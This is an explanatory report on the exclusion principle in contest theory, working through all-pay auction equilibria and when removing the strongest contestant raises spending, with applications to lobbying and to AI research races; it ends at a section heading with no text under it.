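# The Exclusion Principle: When Removing the Strongest Contestant Raises Total Spending

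## Contests in which everyone pays

The exclusion principle is a result in contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions whose losers do not get their money back. In some of these competitions, total spending rises when the strongest participant leaves, because the remaining rivals are closer in strength and compete harder. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved this in *Rigging the lobbying process* (1993) for lobbyists who compete for a politician's favour. Economists use the same family of models for research races, including the one among AI developers, where the principle raises the possibility that the others would speed up if the leading developer paused.

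Economists define a contest more narrowly than a competition. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reserve the word for situations in which people irreversibly use up costly resources to try to win a prize. Economists call these resources effort, whether they are money, time or staff, and neither the winner nor the loser can recover them.

Firms that lobby for a political favour pay whether or not they get it. The law prevents politicians from openly selling a tariff or a licence to the highest bidder, so firms pay beforehand through campaign contributions. The losers don't get their money back because, as Baye and colleagues point out, refunds would make the sale obvious.

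In a research race, the laboratory that comes second has already paid its scientists and run its machines. Current models of AI development have this form. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that push a dangerous technology forward. In its leading example, each firm's profit is its share of a prize, and that share grows with the firm's own technology and shrinks with its rival's. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI labs compete for commercial leadership, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning it. Both models add a shared risk of catastrophe, which an ordinary contest lacks.

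### From effort to a winner

Contests differ in the rule that turns effort into a chance of winning. The harshest rule gives the prize to whoever makes the greatest effort, however small the margin. A contest with this rule is called an all-pay auction. Each contestant chooses an effort, also called a bid, and pays it whether they win or lose. The highest bid wins, and a random draw settles ties. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotion among the uses of this model.

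A gentler rule leaves something to luck. In a Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, spending more raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If the contestants make efforts x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the first one wins with probability

x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The exponent r measures decisiveness, or how strongly the rule favours the larger effort. Suppose the two sides exert efforts of 6 and 4. With r = 0, effort makes no difference and each side wins half the time. With r = 1, the chances are 60 and 40 percent, equal to the shares of total effort. This case is called the lottery contest because each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket. With r = 2, the larger effort wins 69 percent of the time, and with r = 10, about 98 percent. As r grows without limit, luck disappears and the Tullock contest becomes the all-pay auction.

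So the two models are opposite ends of one scale. A politician who only counts contributions is near the all-pay end. A research race in which a lucky experiment can beat a bigger budget is farther from that end, but the theory can't tell us how far, which is an empirical question.

### Strength

How much effort a contestant can justify depends on how much it values the prize and what each unit of effort costs it. In the standard model, only the ratio of value to unit cost matters, and this ratio is the contestant's strength. Suppose one laboratory values a discovery at 200 and pays 20 per experiment, while another values it at 100 and pays 10. Both have a strength of 10, because each would break even at ten experiments if it were certain to win.

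Strength, written v, is the most effort a contestant could make without loss if it were sure of the prize. It equals the value of the prize divided by the cost of a unit of effort. Baye and colleagues derive it from the contestant's payoff, which is the value of the prize, if it wins, minus unit cost times effort. Dividing the payoff by the unit cost changes its scale but not the ranking of the contestant's options, so behaviour stays the same. This step requires that cost rise in proportion to effort. It would fail if each additional experiment cost a laboratory more than the last.

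A higher valuation or a lower cost thus makes a contestant stronger. The two laboratories are equally strong and will choose their efforts in the same way, but the same effort can require different spending, since ten experiments cost the first laboratory twice as much as the second. The leader, the runner-up and the third are the contestants with the highest, second-highest and third-highest strengths, written v1, v2 and v3.

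### Why a predictable bid cannot last

The basic model also assumes complete information, meaning that every contestant knows every other contestant's strength. Even so, contestants in an all-pay auction cannot settle on definite bids.

Suppose two lobbyists, A and B, each have a strength of 10. If B knows that A will bid 4, B can bid slightly more, win, and come out nearly 6 ahead. A would then have done better to bid slightly more than B. The same reasoning pushes the bids up towards 10, where winning is worth nothing and a lobbyist who expects to lose would rather bid zero. But if one bids zero, the other can win with a penny instead of 10. Two pennies would beat that bid, so the bids start rising again.

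Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, prove that with any number of equal contestants, no set of fixed bids is stable. Anyone who makes a positive bid below the top one is certain to lose it and would do better to bid nothing, so in a stable outcome all the positive bids would have to be equal. If there is only one positive bid, the bidder could have won with less. If several contestants tie, any of them could win the whole prize by bidding slightly more. If nobody bids, any contestant could win with a tiny bid.

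Behavior can be stable when contestants choose their efforts unpredictably. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing effort at random according to fixed probabilities, so rivals know the probabilities but not the effort that will be chosen. Contestants may not need to randomize when luck helps decide the winner. In a lottery contest, an extra penny barely changes the odds, so a contestant gains little by narrowly outbidding a rival, and two contestants of strength 10 can each settle on a known effort of 2.5.

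### Two equal bidders

In the all-pay auction, suppose B picks a bid at random between 0 and 10, with every amount equally likely. If A bids 3, A wins three times in ten, which is worth 3 on average and costs 3. Every other bid up to 10 also breaks even on average, and any bid above 10 wins for sure but loses money. A can therefore do no better than to choose at random in the same way, and once A does so, B is in the same position. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A randomises, even though every bid up to 10 pays the same on average, because B could exploit any pattern in A's bids.

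Each lobbyist bids 5 on average, so together they spend an average of 10, the full value of the prize. Each has a half chance of winning, so each wins 5 on average and has an average net gain of zero. In any one contest, the two bids may add up to almost nothing or to almost 20, and half the time their total exceeds the value of the prize. The exclusion principle is about total effort, which means the sum of all the contestants' efforts, averaged over these random outcomes.

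Hillman and Samet cared about this figure because economists had been estimating the social cost of monopolies and trade restrictions by supposing that firms spend the whole value of a government favour competing for it. Economists had justified this by assuming many competing firms, and critics replied that usually only a few firms are in a position to compete. But two firms are enough for total spending to equal the value of the favour on average, and adding more does not raise the total. With three equal contestants, each bids below 1 about 32 percent of the time, against 10 percent with two, and bids a third of 10 on average, so the average total is again 10. The result assumes that contestants care only about their average gain, and people who dislike risk would spend less.

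Baye and colleagues found that a contest with three or more equal contestants has a continuum of equilibria instead of just one. In some, a contestant never bids, or bids either a high amount or nothing, but total effort is 10 in all of them.

### The discouragement effect

Suppose a weaker lobbyist, with a strength of 6, joins the two whose strength is 10. It bids nothing, so the other two bid as they did before. To win, it would have to outbid both of them, and a bid of 5 does that only one time in four. Since the prize is worth 6 to the newcomer, that bid would return 1.5 on average, less than the 5 it spends. No other positive bid would earn it a profit either.

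This is an extreme case of the discouragement effect, in which weaker contestants spend less because a much stronger one is present. In the usual account, the stronger contestant can then spend less too and still stay ahead, so total spending falls. Chowdhury and colleagues report that in experiments the effect is larger for the weaker contestants. If the account is right, removing a dominant contestant might lead the rest to spend more.

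Researchers disagree about how generally the discouragement effect holds. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, reviewed the common models of one-round, two-player contests and found only one, counting mathematically equivalent variants as the same model, that shows the effect exactly as described. They also give an example of a tournament in which any gap in ability raises total effort.

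How a gap in strength affects total spending depends on how the gap arises. Under Drugov and Ryvkin's formula for the lottery contest, two contestants of strength 10 spend 5 in total. If one contestant's strength rises to 20, the weaker one cuts spending from 2.5 to about 2.2, but the stronger one increases it to about 4.4, and the total rises to about 6.7. If the strengths are instead 15 and 5, which keeps the average at 10, the total falls to 3.75. Total spending can therefore rise or fall when the weaker contestant is discouraged. Drugov and Ryvkin prove their results for contests in which predictable efforts are stable. This excludes the all-pay auction, for which the bids must be worked out directly.

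### The organiser's question and the departure question

The earliest work on exclusion took the perspective of someone who profits from the spending. In the 1993 paper, Baye and colleagues asked how a politician could get the most out of lobbyists, and found that excluding some of them, in particular those who value the favour most, may bring in more. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, likewise treat the bids as a seller's revenue. The question for an organiser who controls entry is which set of contestants makes total spending as large as possible.

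The departure question is what happens to spending when a particular contestant leaves. A firm may go bankrupt, lose a court case or decide to quit. Nobody selected the departing contestant to raise revenue, and it may well not be the one an organiser would have excluded.

Deciding whether to exclude a contestant and predicting the effect of a contestant's departure involve some of the same arithmetic. If excluding a certain lobbyist raises the politician's takings, that lobbyist's retirement does too, provided nothing else changes. But an organiser who learns that exclusion would not raise spending needs to know nothing more, whereas someone facing an actual departure still wants to know how much spending will fall and who will do the remaining spending.

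The two questions also differ in whether more spending is welcome. The politician receives it as income, but Hillman and Samet count the same money as a loss to society. In a research race, extra effort may lead to an earlier cure or to an accident. Gan studies a question close to the departure question, which is how rival AI labs respond when one lab alone adopts the slower pace that would suit them all. In Gan's model the rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace, and Gan warns that their response depends on how the prize is structured.

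## Why removing the strongest bidder can raise total spending

Politicians with a licence or contract to award often announce a shortlist before they choose. In their 1993 paper on lobbying, Baye and colleagues asked why politicians do this, whether the shortlist contains the best candidates, and whether the best candidate always wins. They assumed that politicians award such prizes out of self-interest, which they called a "perhaps overly jaded" view. A self-interested politician wants the shortlist that brings in the most money, and that shortlist may leave out the lobbyist who wants the prize most.

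In an all-pay auction, leaving the weakest lobbyists off the shortlist gains the politician nothing, because a weak lobbyist facing two stronger ones already bids zero. The politician can change total spending only by removing a lobbyist whose presence affects what the others bid.

In the model, as Gale and Stegeman set it out, the politician first announces the finalists, who then compete in an all-pay auction. The politician doesn't care who wins. The announcement matters because the finalists base their bids on who else is competing. If the politician secretly decided to ignore the strongest lobbyist's bid, the others would still bid as if that lobbyist could win, so their bids would not rise.

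To choose a shortlist, then, the politician needs to know how much total effort each possible field would produce.

### How three unequal bidders behave

Suppose three lobbyists have strengths of 30, 16 and 15. A unit of effort costs each of them one unit of money, so a lobbyist's strength is what the favour is worth to it. Fehr and Schmid (2017) used these numbers in a laboratory experiment in *Exclusion in the all-pay auction*. Hillman and Riley (1989) studied lobbyists who value a prize differently in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, and Baye and colleagues gave a rigorous proof of the resulting equilibrium in a 1990 working paper. The main steps of the proof are easy to follow with numbers.

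The runner-up loses money on any bid above 16, even if it wins, and the third loses money on any bid above 15. The leader therefore has no reason to bid more than slightly above 16. A bid just above 16 would win for certain and leave the leader 14 ahead, so in equilibrium the leader's average net gain must be at least 14, or v1 − v2.

The bids must also extend down to zero. If the leader never bid below, say, 3, its rivals would not waste money on bids between 0 and 3, so the leader could lower its bid of 3 and win just as often.

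A contestant only randomises among bids that are equally good, so the leader's smallest bids must also earn it at least 14 on average. A bid close to zero can earn that much only if both rivals often bid zero. A rival gains nothing by bidding zero, and would not do so if another bid gave it a positive average gain. The runner-up and the third contestant therefore each have an average net gain of zero.

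This also determines the highest bid. If nobody ever bid more than 14, the runner-up could bid slightly more than 14, be certain to win and gain nearly 2, which contradicts its net gain of zero. Bids must therefore go up to 16, and the leader's average net gain is exactly 14.

These net gains determine the bid probabilities. The runner-up breaks even on a bid of x only if its chance of winning, multiplied by v2, equals x. It wins when the leader bids less than x, so the chance of that must be x/v2. The leader therefore picks its bid uniformly between 0 and v2, and its average bid is v2/2, which is 8 here.

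For the leader to come out v1 − v2 ahead at every bid x, the chance that the runner-up bids less than x must be

1 − v2/v1 + x/v1.

Setting x to zero gives the probability that the runner-up stays out, 1 − v2/v1, which is 47 percent with strengths of 30 and 16. Otherwise, the runner-up also bids uniformly between 0 and 16. Its average bid, counting the zeros, is v2²/(2v1), or 4.27.

The third bidder bids nothing. Even if the third bidder had to beat only the leader, a bid of x would win with probability x/16. The prize is worth 15 to the third bidder, so the expected winnings would be 15x/16, which is less than the bid.

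Adding the two average bids gives total effort:

(v2/2)(1 + v2/v1).

With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, total spending is 12.27. It would be 16 if the leader were only as strong as the runner-up, and it falls towards 8 as the leader gets stronger. Hillman and Riley used unequal valuations to explain why few parties compete for political influence, and why those that do spend little compared with what the favours are worth.

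Each lobbyist's random choice has to keep its opponent indifferent, so the leader's bids depend on the runner-up's strength, v2, and not on its own. The runner-up's chance of staying out depends on both v1 and v2. A leader with a strength of 51 would bid exactly as a leader with a strength of 30 does, but the runner-up would stay out 69 percent of the time instead of 47 percent. Against this runner-up, the leader bids 8 on average however strong it is, so a stronger leader lowers total effort only because the runner-up bids less often. This differs from the usual account of the discouragement effect, in which the favourite relaxes once its rivals give up.

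In equilibrium, the best candidate does not always win, which also answers one of the questions from 1993. The leader wins with probability 1 − v2/(2v1), which is 73 percent in this example, and the runner-up wins otherwise.

### Taking the leader away

Removing the leader makes the former runner-up the stronger of two closely matched lobbyists. The same formula applies with v2 in place of v1 and v3 in place of v2, so total effort becomes (v3/2)(1 + v3/v2). The table gives the average bids when v1 is 30, when v1 is 51, and when there is no leader.

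| Field | Leader's average bid | Runner-up's | Third's | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 16 and 15 | 8.00 | 4.27 | 0 | 12.27 |
| 51, 16 and 15 | 8.00 | 2.51 | 0 | 10.51 |
| 16 and 15 | – | 7.50 | 7.03 | 14.53 |

If a politician excludes a leading lobbyist who values the prize at 30, the politician loses the 8 that lobbyist pays on average. But the runner-up then pays 3.23 more on average, and the third lobbyist, who used to pay nothing, pays 7.03. Total spending rises by 18 percent. If the leader values the prize at 51, exclusion raises total spending by 38 percent, because the runner-up bids less against a stronger leader.

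Most of the spending that replaces the leader's comes from the third-strongest bidder. That bidder spends nothing while the leader is present, but its strength largely determines whether total spending rises once the leader is removed.

The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Against a leader of strength 18, the runner-up stays out only 11 percent of the time, and the three lobbyists together spend 15.11. Removing that leader would reduce the total to 14.53. Exclusion raises total spending only once the leader's strength passes about 19.6, roughly 22 percent above the runner-up's. So when the third lobbyist is nearly as strong as the runner-up, the leader needs only a fairly modest advantage for exclusion to raise spending.

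The prediction that exclusion raises spending is fragile because it relies on the leader randomising its bid, when a safe bid would earn it almost as much. A leader that values the prize at 30 could always bid slightly over 16, win every time and net about 14. The politician would then collect at least 16 with the leader in the field, compared with 14.53 without it. This safe bid is not part of an equilibrium, because a runner-up that expected it would stay out, and the leader would then want to bid less.

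### Deriving the total from expected payoffs

The same totals can be derived from each lobbyist's net gain, which is the value of what it wins minus its bid. On average, total effort equals the prize's value to the winner minus the sum of all the lobbyists' net gains.

With a leader who values the prize at 30, the winner's value averages 26.27, because the leader wins 73 percent of the time and the runner-up 27 percent. The leader's net gain is 14 and the other lobbyists gain nothing, which leaves 12.27 for the politician. Without the leader, the winner's value averages only 15.53, but the lobbyists' net gain falls to 1, the difference between the top two remaining values of 16 and 15, which leaves 14.53 for the politician. Total spending rises because excluding the leader reduces the lobbyists' net gain by more than it reduces the winner's average value.

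The general version needs only one fact about behaviour, the leader's average bid. Call it b. The leader's average winnings must cover its bids and its net gain, so they equal b + v1 − v2. Dividing by v1 gives the leader's chance of winning, and the chance that somebody else wins is (v2 − b)/v1. The rivals break even, so on average they spend exactly what they win, which is v2 times that chance. Adding the leader's own bids gives

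total effort = v2²/v1 + (1 − v2/v1) × b.

Substituting v2/2 for b gives the earlier formula. Baye and colleagues cite this equation in their 1996 paper as the first theorem of the 1993 article.

The equation is most useful when several rivals tie for second place. There is then a continuum of equilibria, ranging from one rival doing all the bidding against the leader to several taking part. In the 1990 paper, Baye and colleagues used this to question the idea that political contests naturally come down to two contenders. They suggested it might explain why incumbents in presidential campaigns, for example, typically face more than two challengers.

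In every equilibrium, the leader's expected net gain is v1 − v2 and everyone else's is zero, so total effort can vary only through b, the leader's average bid. Take strengths of 20, 10 and 10, a scaled-up version of an example in the 1996 paper. If one of the tied rivals stays out, the leader bids 5 on average and total effort is 7.5. If the two rivals use the same strategy, the leader's average bid falls to 4.48 and the total to 7.24. Baye and colleagues proved that these are the highest and lowest possible equilibrium totals.

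The politician therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the lobbyists will play. Total effort is at most 7.5 when the leader competes, but averages 10 when the leader is excluded and two equal lobbyists remain. Whenever the second- and third-strongest lobbyists are equally strong, removing a stronger leader raises total effort in every equilibrium.

The 1996 paper applies the analysis to firms that lobby for a monopoly over a public utility. A consumer organisation lobbies against them for a price equal to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. A winning firm earns the monopoly profit, while consumers who win save that profit and also avoid the deadweight loss, the benefit they would lose by buying less at the monopoly price. The consumer organisation therefore has more at stake than any firm, and the firms' stakes are equal.

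Suppose the monopoly profit is 10 and the deadweight loss is 5, so the consumers' strength is 15 and each firm's is 10. Total effort is at most 8.33 if the consumers take part and 10 if the regulator excludes them, so a regulator who pockets the lobbying money would prefer to hear only from the firms. Excluding the consumers would make society worse off, however. Baye and colleagues show that if all lobbying spending is wasted, the expected social loss equals the monopoly profit of 10 when the consumers compete. If the regulator excludes them, the loss rises to 15, because the firms waste 10 on lobbying and one of them is certain to win, which adds the deadweight loss of 5.

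### The condition in ratios

Whether removal raises total effort depends only on how the strengths compare with one another. Let a be v2/v1, the runner-up's strength as a share of the leader's, and let t be v3/v2, the third's strength as a share of the runner-up's. Comparing the two totals and dividing both by v2/2 shows that removing the leader raises total effort only if

t + t² > 1 + a.

The leader is far ahead when a is small, and the two contestants behind it are well matched when t is close to 1. Removing the leader raises total spending when a is small enough for the given t. For strengths of 30, 16 and 15, a is 0.53 and t is 0.94. The left side of the inequality is then 1.82 and the right side is 1.53, so removal raises total spending.

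If all the contestants value the prize equally, their strengths differ only because their costs of effort do. We can then check the condition using only their relative costs, without knowing what the prize is worth.

The next table shows how strong the leader must be for its removal to raise total effort.

| Third's strength as a share of the runner-up's | Leader's strength must exceed |
|---|---|
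| 100% | the runner-up's, by any margin |
| 95% | 1.17 times the runner-up's |
| 90% | 1.41 times |
| 80% | 2.27 times |
| 70% | 5.26 times |
| 65% | 13.8 times |
| below about 62% | no lead is large enough |

The last row shows the limit as a approaches zero, which represents an overwhelmingly strong leader. The condition becomes t + t² > 1, or t > 0.618. If the third contestant has less than about 62 percent of the runner-up's strength, removing the leader cannot raise total effort, however dominant the leader is.

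Fehr and Schmid summarise the condition more loosely, writing that exclusion raises total effort if the leader is sufficiently strong compared with the others, though the gap between the other two also matters. Their summary fails with strengths of 1,000, 10 and 6. The leader is a hundred times as strong as the runner-up, yet total effort is 5.05 with the leader and 4.80 without it. However dominant the leader is, it still bids 5 on average to hold off a runner-up with a strength of 10, and the two remaining contestants have to make up that amount. A third contestant with a strength of 6 is too weak to make the runner-up bid enough to do so.

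At the other extreme, the leader and the runner-up are equally strong, so a equals 1. The condition then requires t + t² to be more than 2, which is impossible because t cannot exceed 1. The two strongest contestants spend v2 between them, and if one of them leaves, the remaining contestants spend at most v3. Total spending therefore stays the same if the third contestant is as strong as the first two, and falls if the third is weaker.

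Removing the leader can never double total effort, because the total is always more than v2/2 with the leader present and at most v2 without it. The increase comes close to that limit only if the leader is overwhelmingly strong and the other two are equal.

### Choosing the best shortlist

A politician can usually exclude more than one lobbyist. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, treat exclusion as a crude kind of handicapping, in which the politician multiplies each lobbyist's bid by 1 or 0. With many lobbyists, many shortlists are possible, but few are worth considering.

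If the strengths all differ, total effort depends only on the two strongest finalists, since weaker lobbyists bid nothing and can stay on the list without changing the total. If the politician has left out somebody whose strength lies between those two, replacing the stronger finalist with that person would raise total effort, because the weaker finalist would face a closer opponent and stay out less often. The best pair must therefore be adjacent in strength, a feature of the 1993 result that Dahm (2018) notes in *Semi-Targeted All-Pay Auctions*.

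With four lobbyists whose strengths are 100, 25, 19 and 18, the politician needs to compare only three pairs. The top two would spend 15.6 in total, the middle two 16.7 and the bottom two 17.5, so the best shortlist excludes the two lobbyists who want the favour most.

The 62 percent threshold applies to removing the leader alone. A politician who can remove several lobbyists may gain even when removing only the leader would not help. If a fourth lobbyist with a strength of 6 joins the field of 1,000, 10 and 6, removing only the leader still lowers total effort, from 5.05 to at most 4.80. Removing the runner-up as well leaves two equal lobbyists and raises total effort to 6. An organiser choosing a shortlist would find this gain by considering the whole ranking. If the leader leaves of its own accord and the others stay, total effort still falls.

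The model gives politicians a reason to announce shortlists and leave the keenest lobbyist off them, but it doesn't establish that real politicians have this motive. Gale and Stegeman argued that a politician who is free to choose another award rule never needs to exclude the keenest lobbyist. They suggested a more ordinary explanation for shortlists, that a quick first screening saves the work of studying every candidate closely.

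## Four different ways spending can rise

A warning that "the others will race harder" once the leader has gone can mean four things. The remaining rivals may together make more effort than they did before. Their combined effort may exceed what the whole field, including the leader, made before. The highest effort by any one contestant may rise. Or the contestants may spend more money, which differs from making more effort if some work more cheaply than others.

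The 1993 exclusion principle concerns total effort. Excluding the strongest contestant raises total effort if t + t² exceeds 1 + a, where a is the runner-up's strength divided by the leader's and t is the third contestant's strength divided by the runner-up's. The conditions for the other three measures were derived for this report from the equilibrium bids that Baye and colleagues set out in 1996. They hold for an all-pay auction with complete information and three contestants of different strengths.

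### The remaining rivals' effort

While the leader is present, the third bids nothing and the runner-up bids a × v2/2 on average. Once the leader has gone, the two of them together bid (t + t²) × v2/2. Their combined effort therefore rises if

t + t² > a.

This condition is easy to meet because the leader's lost effort isn't subtracted from the increase. Since a is at most 1, the rivals' effort always rises if the third contestant has more than about 62 percent of the runner-up's strength. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the rivals' effort more than triples, from 4.27 to 14.53, while total effort rises by only 18 percent.

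Removing the leader can still reduce the rivals' effort if the third contestant is weak and the leader was only slightly ahead. With strengths of 11, 10 and 5, their effort drops from 4.55 to 3.75 because the runner-up now faces a much weaker opponent.

The combined effort of the runner-up and the third contestant can also rise while the runner-up's own effort falls. With strengths of 12, 10 and 6, the runner-up cuts its average effort from 4.17 to 3 when the leader leaves. The third contestant's effort rises from zero to 1.8, so the pair's total still rises, to 4.8. The runner-up's own effort rises only if t exceeds a, which means that its new opponent must be proportionally closer to it in strength than the old one was.

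### The highest single effort

The highest bid is below some amount x only if both active contestants bid less than x. With the leader present, the chance of this is the product of the two separate chances:

(x/v2) × (1 − v2/v1 + x/v1).

Averaging over all the possible values of the highest bid gives

(v2/6)(3 + a).

The average highest bid equals the leader's average bid plus a third of the runner-up's. The runner-up raises the highest bid only by outbidding the leader, and then only by the difference, so on average two thirds of its bid adds nothing. With strengths of 30, 16 and 15, the leader contributes 8 and the runner-up a third of 4.27, for a total of 9.42.

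After the leader leaves, the same calculation for the remaining pair gives (v3/6)(3 + t). The highest effort therefore rises if

3t + t² > 3 + a.

In the example, the expected highest bid rises by only about 4 percent, from 9.42 to 9.84. The stronger active contestant now bids 7.5 on average instead of 8. The weaker one bids 7.03 instead of 4.27, but only a third of that increase adds to the expected highest bid. Most of the extra effort comes from the eventual loser.

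Even if the leader is overwhelmingly strong, removing the leader raises the highest effort only if 3t + t² exceeds 3, where t is the third contestant's strength as a fraction of the runner-up's. The third contestant therefore needs at least about 79 percent of the runner-up's strength. The increase can never exceed a third, which is less than the possible gain in total effort.

### Outlay when costs differ

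Outlay is what the effort costs those who make it. Suppose three laboratories compete for the same prize of 240, and a unit of effort costs them 8, 15 and 16 respectively. Dividing the prize by these costs gives the familiar strengths of 30, 16 and 15.

The leading laboratory puts in 8 units of effort on average, at a cost of 64. The runner-up puts in 4.27 units, but each unit costs it nearly twice as much, so it also spends 64. In the model, any two active contestants competing for the same prize spend the same amount on average. Together, the two laboratories spend 128, or 53 percent of the prize. When the leader leaves, the other two spend 112.5 each, for a total of 225, or 94 percent of the prize.

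In general, outlay as a share of the prize is a with the leader and t without it, so it rises if

t > a.

On average, the contestants together spend the value of the prize minus the strongest contestant's net gain. The leading laboratory's cost advantage lets it keep 47 percent of the prize. Its successor's advantage over its opponent is only one unit of cost, so it keeps 6 percent.

This condition applies only if the prize is worth the same to everyone. If the contestants value it differently but have equal costs, outlay rises exactly when effort does, so the condition for total effort applies to both.

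### When the measures disagree

In another example, the strengths are 20, 10 and 6, the prize is 60, and the unit costs are 3, 6 and 10. The leader and the runner-up make 5 and 2.5 units of effort and spend 15 each. Without the leader, the remaining two make 3 and 1.8 units and spend 18 each. Total effort falls from 7.5 to 4.8, while total spending rises from 50 to 60 percent of the prize. The average cost of a unit of effort rises from 4 to 7.5 because all of the effort now comes from contestants with higher unit costs than the leader.

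| Measure | Rises if | Strengths 30, 16, 15 | Strengths 20, 10, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining rivals' effort | t + t² > a | 4.27 to 14.53 | 2.50 to 4.80 |
| Outlay, same prize for all | t > a | 53% to 94% of the prize | 50% to 60% of the prize |
| Total effort | t + t² > 1 + a | 12.27 to 14.53 | 7.50 to 4.80 |
| Highest effort | 3t + t² > 3 + a | 9.42 to 9.84 | 5.83 to 3.60 |

The table lists the conditions from easiest to hardest to meet, and each condition implies all those above it. For example, if the highest effort rises, total effort must rise too. Subtracting 2t from the left side of the last condition and 2 from the right gives the condition for total effort, and the inequality still holds because 2t is never more than 2. Similar steps lead to the conditions for outlay and the rivals' effort. The reverse doesn't hold, so evidence that the remaining rivals are making more effort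 doesn't show that anything else in the table has increased.

The conditions differ widely. The next table shows how many times stronger the leader must be than the runner-up for its removal to raise each of the three new measures.

| Third's strength as a share of the runner-up's | Rivals' effort | Outlay | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | any lead | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| 90% | any lead | 1.11 | 1.96 |
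| 80% | any lead | 1.25 | 25 |
| 70% | any lead | 1.43 | no lead is enough |
| 50% | 1.33 | 2 | no lead is enough |

If the third contestant is 80 percent as strong as the runner-up, removing a leader who is 2.5 times as strong as the runner-up raises total effort. But the highest effort rises only if the leader is more than 25 times as strong as the runner-up.

### Who should care about which measure

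A politician who takes bribes cares about total payments. A unit of money costs every lobbyist the same, so here total effort equals total outlay.

A critic of waste adds up the same payments but hopes the total is small. Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* links these opposite aims to two branches of contest theory. Studies of rent-seeking, in which people compete for favours and produce nothing useful, treat the least possible effort as the social goal, whereas the organiser of a designed contest may want the most.

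When costs differ, the critic should count outlay rather than effort, because a contestant with cheap lobbyists can make a lot of effort while using few resources. In the example with strengths of 20, 10 and 6, total effort falls when the leader leaves, so a critic who looked only at effort would welcome the change, even though the remaining contestants waste a larger share of the prize.

Some payments, such as bribes, are not wasted, because someone else receives the money. In their 1996 example of firms and consumers lobbying over a monopoly, Baye and colleagues therefore count only a fraction of the lobbying money as a loss to society. With the earlier monopoly profit of 10 and deadweight loss of 5, and half the money wasted, the expected social loss is 5.83 if the consumers compete against a single active firm and 10 if the regulator excludes them. Even if none of the money is wasted,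 exclusion raises the loss from 1.67 to 5, because it guarantees that a monopolist wins. The social cost therefore depends on who wins as well as on how much everyone spends.

A research sponsor may care only about the best result. Seel and Wasser (2014), in *On optimal head starts in all-pay auctions*, give the example of an organiser who receives several prototypes or algorithms and plans to use one. Such a sponsor would want to remove the leader only under the strictest of the four conditions. It is harder to choose a measure for a dangerous technology, because the danger might depend on the fastest developer or on the whole field.

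The winner's effort can also be a concern. Barbieri and Serena (2024), in *Winner's Effort in Multi-Battle Team Contests*, point out that in an election the winning party's campaign money may matter more than the loser's, because donors may expect favours in return and only the winner can grant them.

### Designing a contest for the best entry

Most work on contest design has focused on raising total effort, but a smaller literature examines how the best design changes if only the top entry counts. In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) studied how much effort is lost when the sponsor gets nothing from the losing entries, as in Netflix's million-dollar competition for an algorithm that beat its own by 10 percent. They assumed that each entrant knows only its own skill and that all skills come from the same probability distribution. Under a rule that rewards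 the best entry, the highest effort is then at least half of total effort on average, however many people enter.

When strengths are known and differ, the formulas above give a higher minimum share. The highest effort is always at least two thirds of the total, and nearly all of it when one contestant is far ahead. Removing the leader from the field of 30, 16 and 15 lowers the share from 77 to 68 percent, so the sponsor gets more total effort but can use a smaller share of it.

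The best structure for a competition can depend on the organiser's aim. Moldovanu and Sela (2004), in *Contest Architecture*, compared one large contest with a tournament in which the winners of separate divisions meet in a final. If costs rise in proportion to effort, a single contest for one large prize maximises total effort. If there are enough contestants, an organiser who wants the highest individual effort does better with two divisions and a final.

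The best shortlist also depends on whether the organiser wants the highest individual effort or the most total effort. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) models an organiser who observes everyone's ability and admits only the ablest, rather than removing the strongest contestant as the exclusion principle does. Those admitted then know that they face strong opponents. The highest effort is greatest with two finalists and a single prize, because each additional finalist lowers everyone's chance of winning and so reduces the effort worth making. Maximising total effort generally requires a longer list and several equal prizes, although in a very large field the best list never includes more than about 32 percent of applicants.

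Seel and Wasser studied a contest between two contestants with equal prospects, each of whom knows privately what the prize is worth to it. The organiser may give one of them a head start. Any head start lowers total effort, but a moderate one raises the expected highest effort, because the contestant without it bids more aggressively when it values the prize highly. If each contestant's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, their formulas imply that the best head start for raising the expected highest effort increases it by about 1 percent and lowers total effort by about 6 percent.

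When luck can decide the winner, the contestant who exerts the most effort may lose, so researchers usually study the winner's effort rather than the highest effort. Serena (2017), in *Quality contests*, found that an organiser who wants to maximise the winner's effort may gain by excluding weak contestants and tilting the contest against the underdog. Barbieri and Serena (2022), in *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, reached a compatible result for two equal players in a best-of-three match. To maximise total effort, and so avoid a dull game for the audience, the organiser should handicap the first-round winner enough to make the second round even. To maximise the winner's effort, as when hoping for a world record, the organiser should impose a milder handicap that leaves the first-round winner a 56 percent chance of winning the second round.

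In most of these models the contestants are equal at the start, or know only their own ability, so there is no known leader to remove. They show that the organiser's aim matters, but they don't test the condition for the highest effort derived above. *On the optimal design of biased contests* (Fu and Wu, 2020) comes closer, because its contestants have known and unequal strengths. Luck affects who wins, and the organiser can favour or handicap each contestant separately. To maximise total effort, the organiser should keep at least three contestants active and keep everyone's chance of winning below one half. To maximise the winner's effort, the organiser should keep only the two strongest. Under both aims, any exclusion starts with the weakest contestant, whereas the politician in the 1993 model excludes the strongest.

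## When luck also decides the winner

Baye and colleagues proved the exclusion principle for contests in which the highest effort always wins. Few real contests work this way. A politician may prefer an old friend to a bigger donor, and a research team with a small budget may find the answer first. The Tullock contest models such luck with an exponent r. When r is lower, a larger effort improves the odds of winning less. Whether removing the leader can still raise total effort depends on r.

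### The lottery contest

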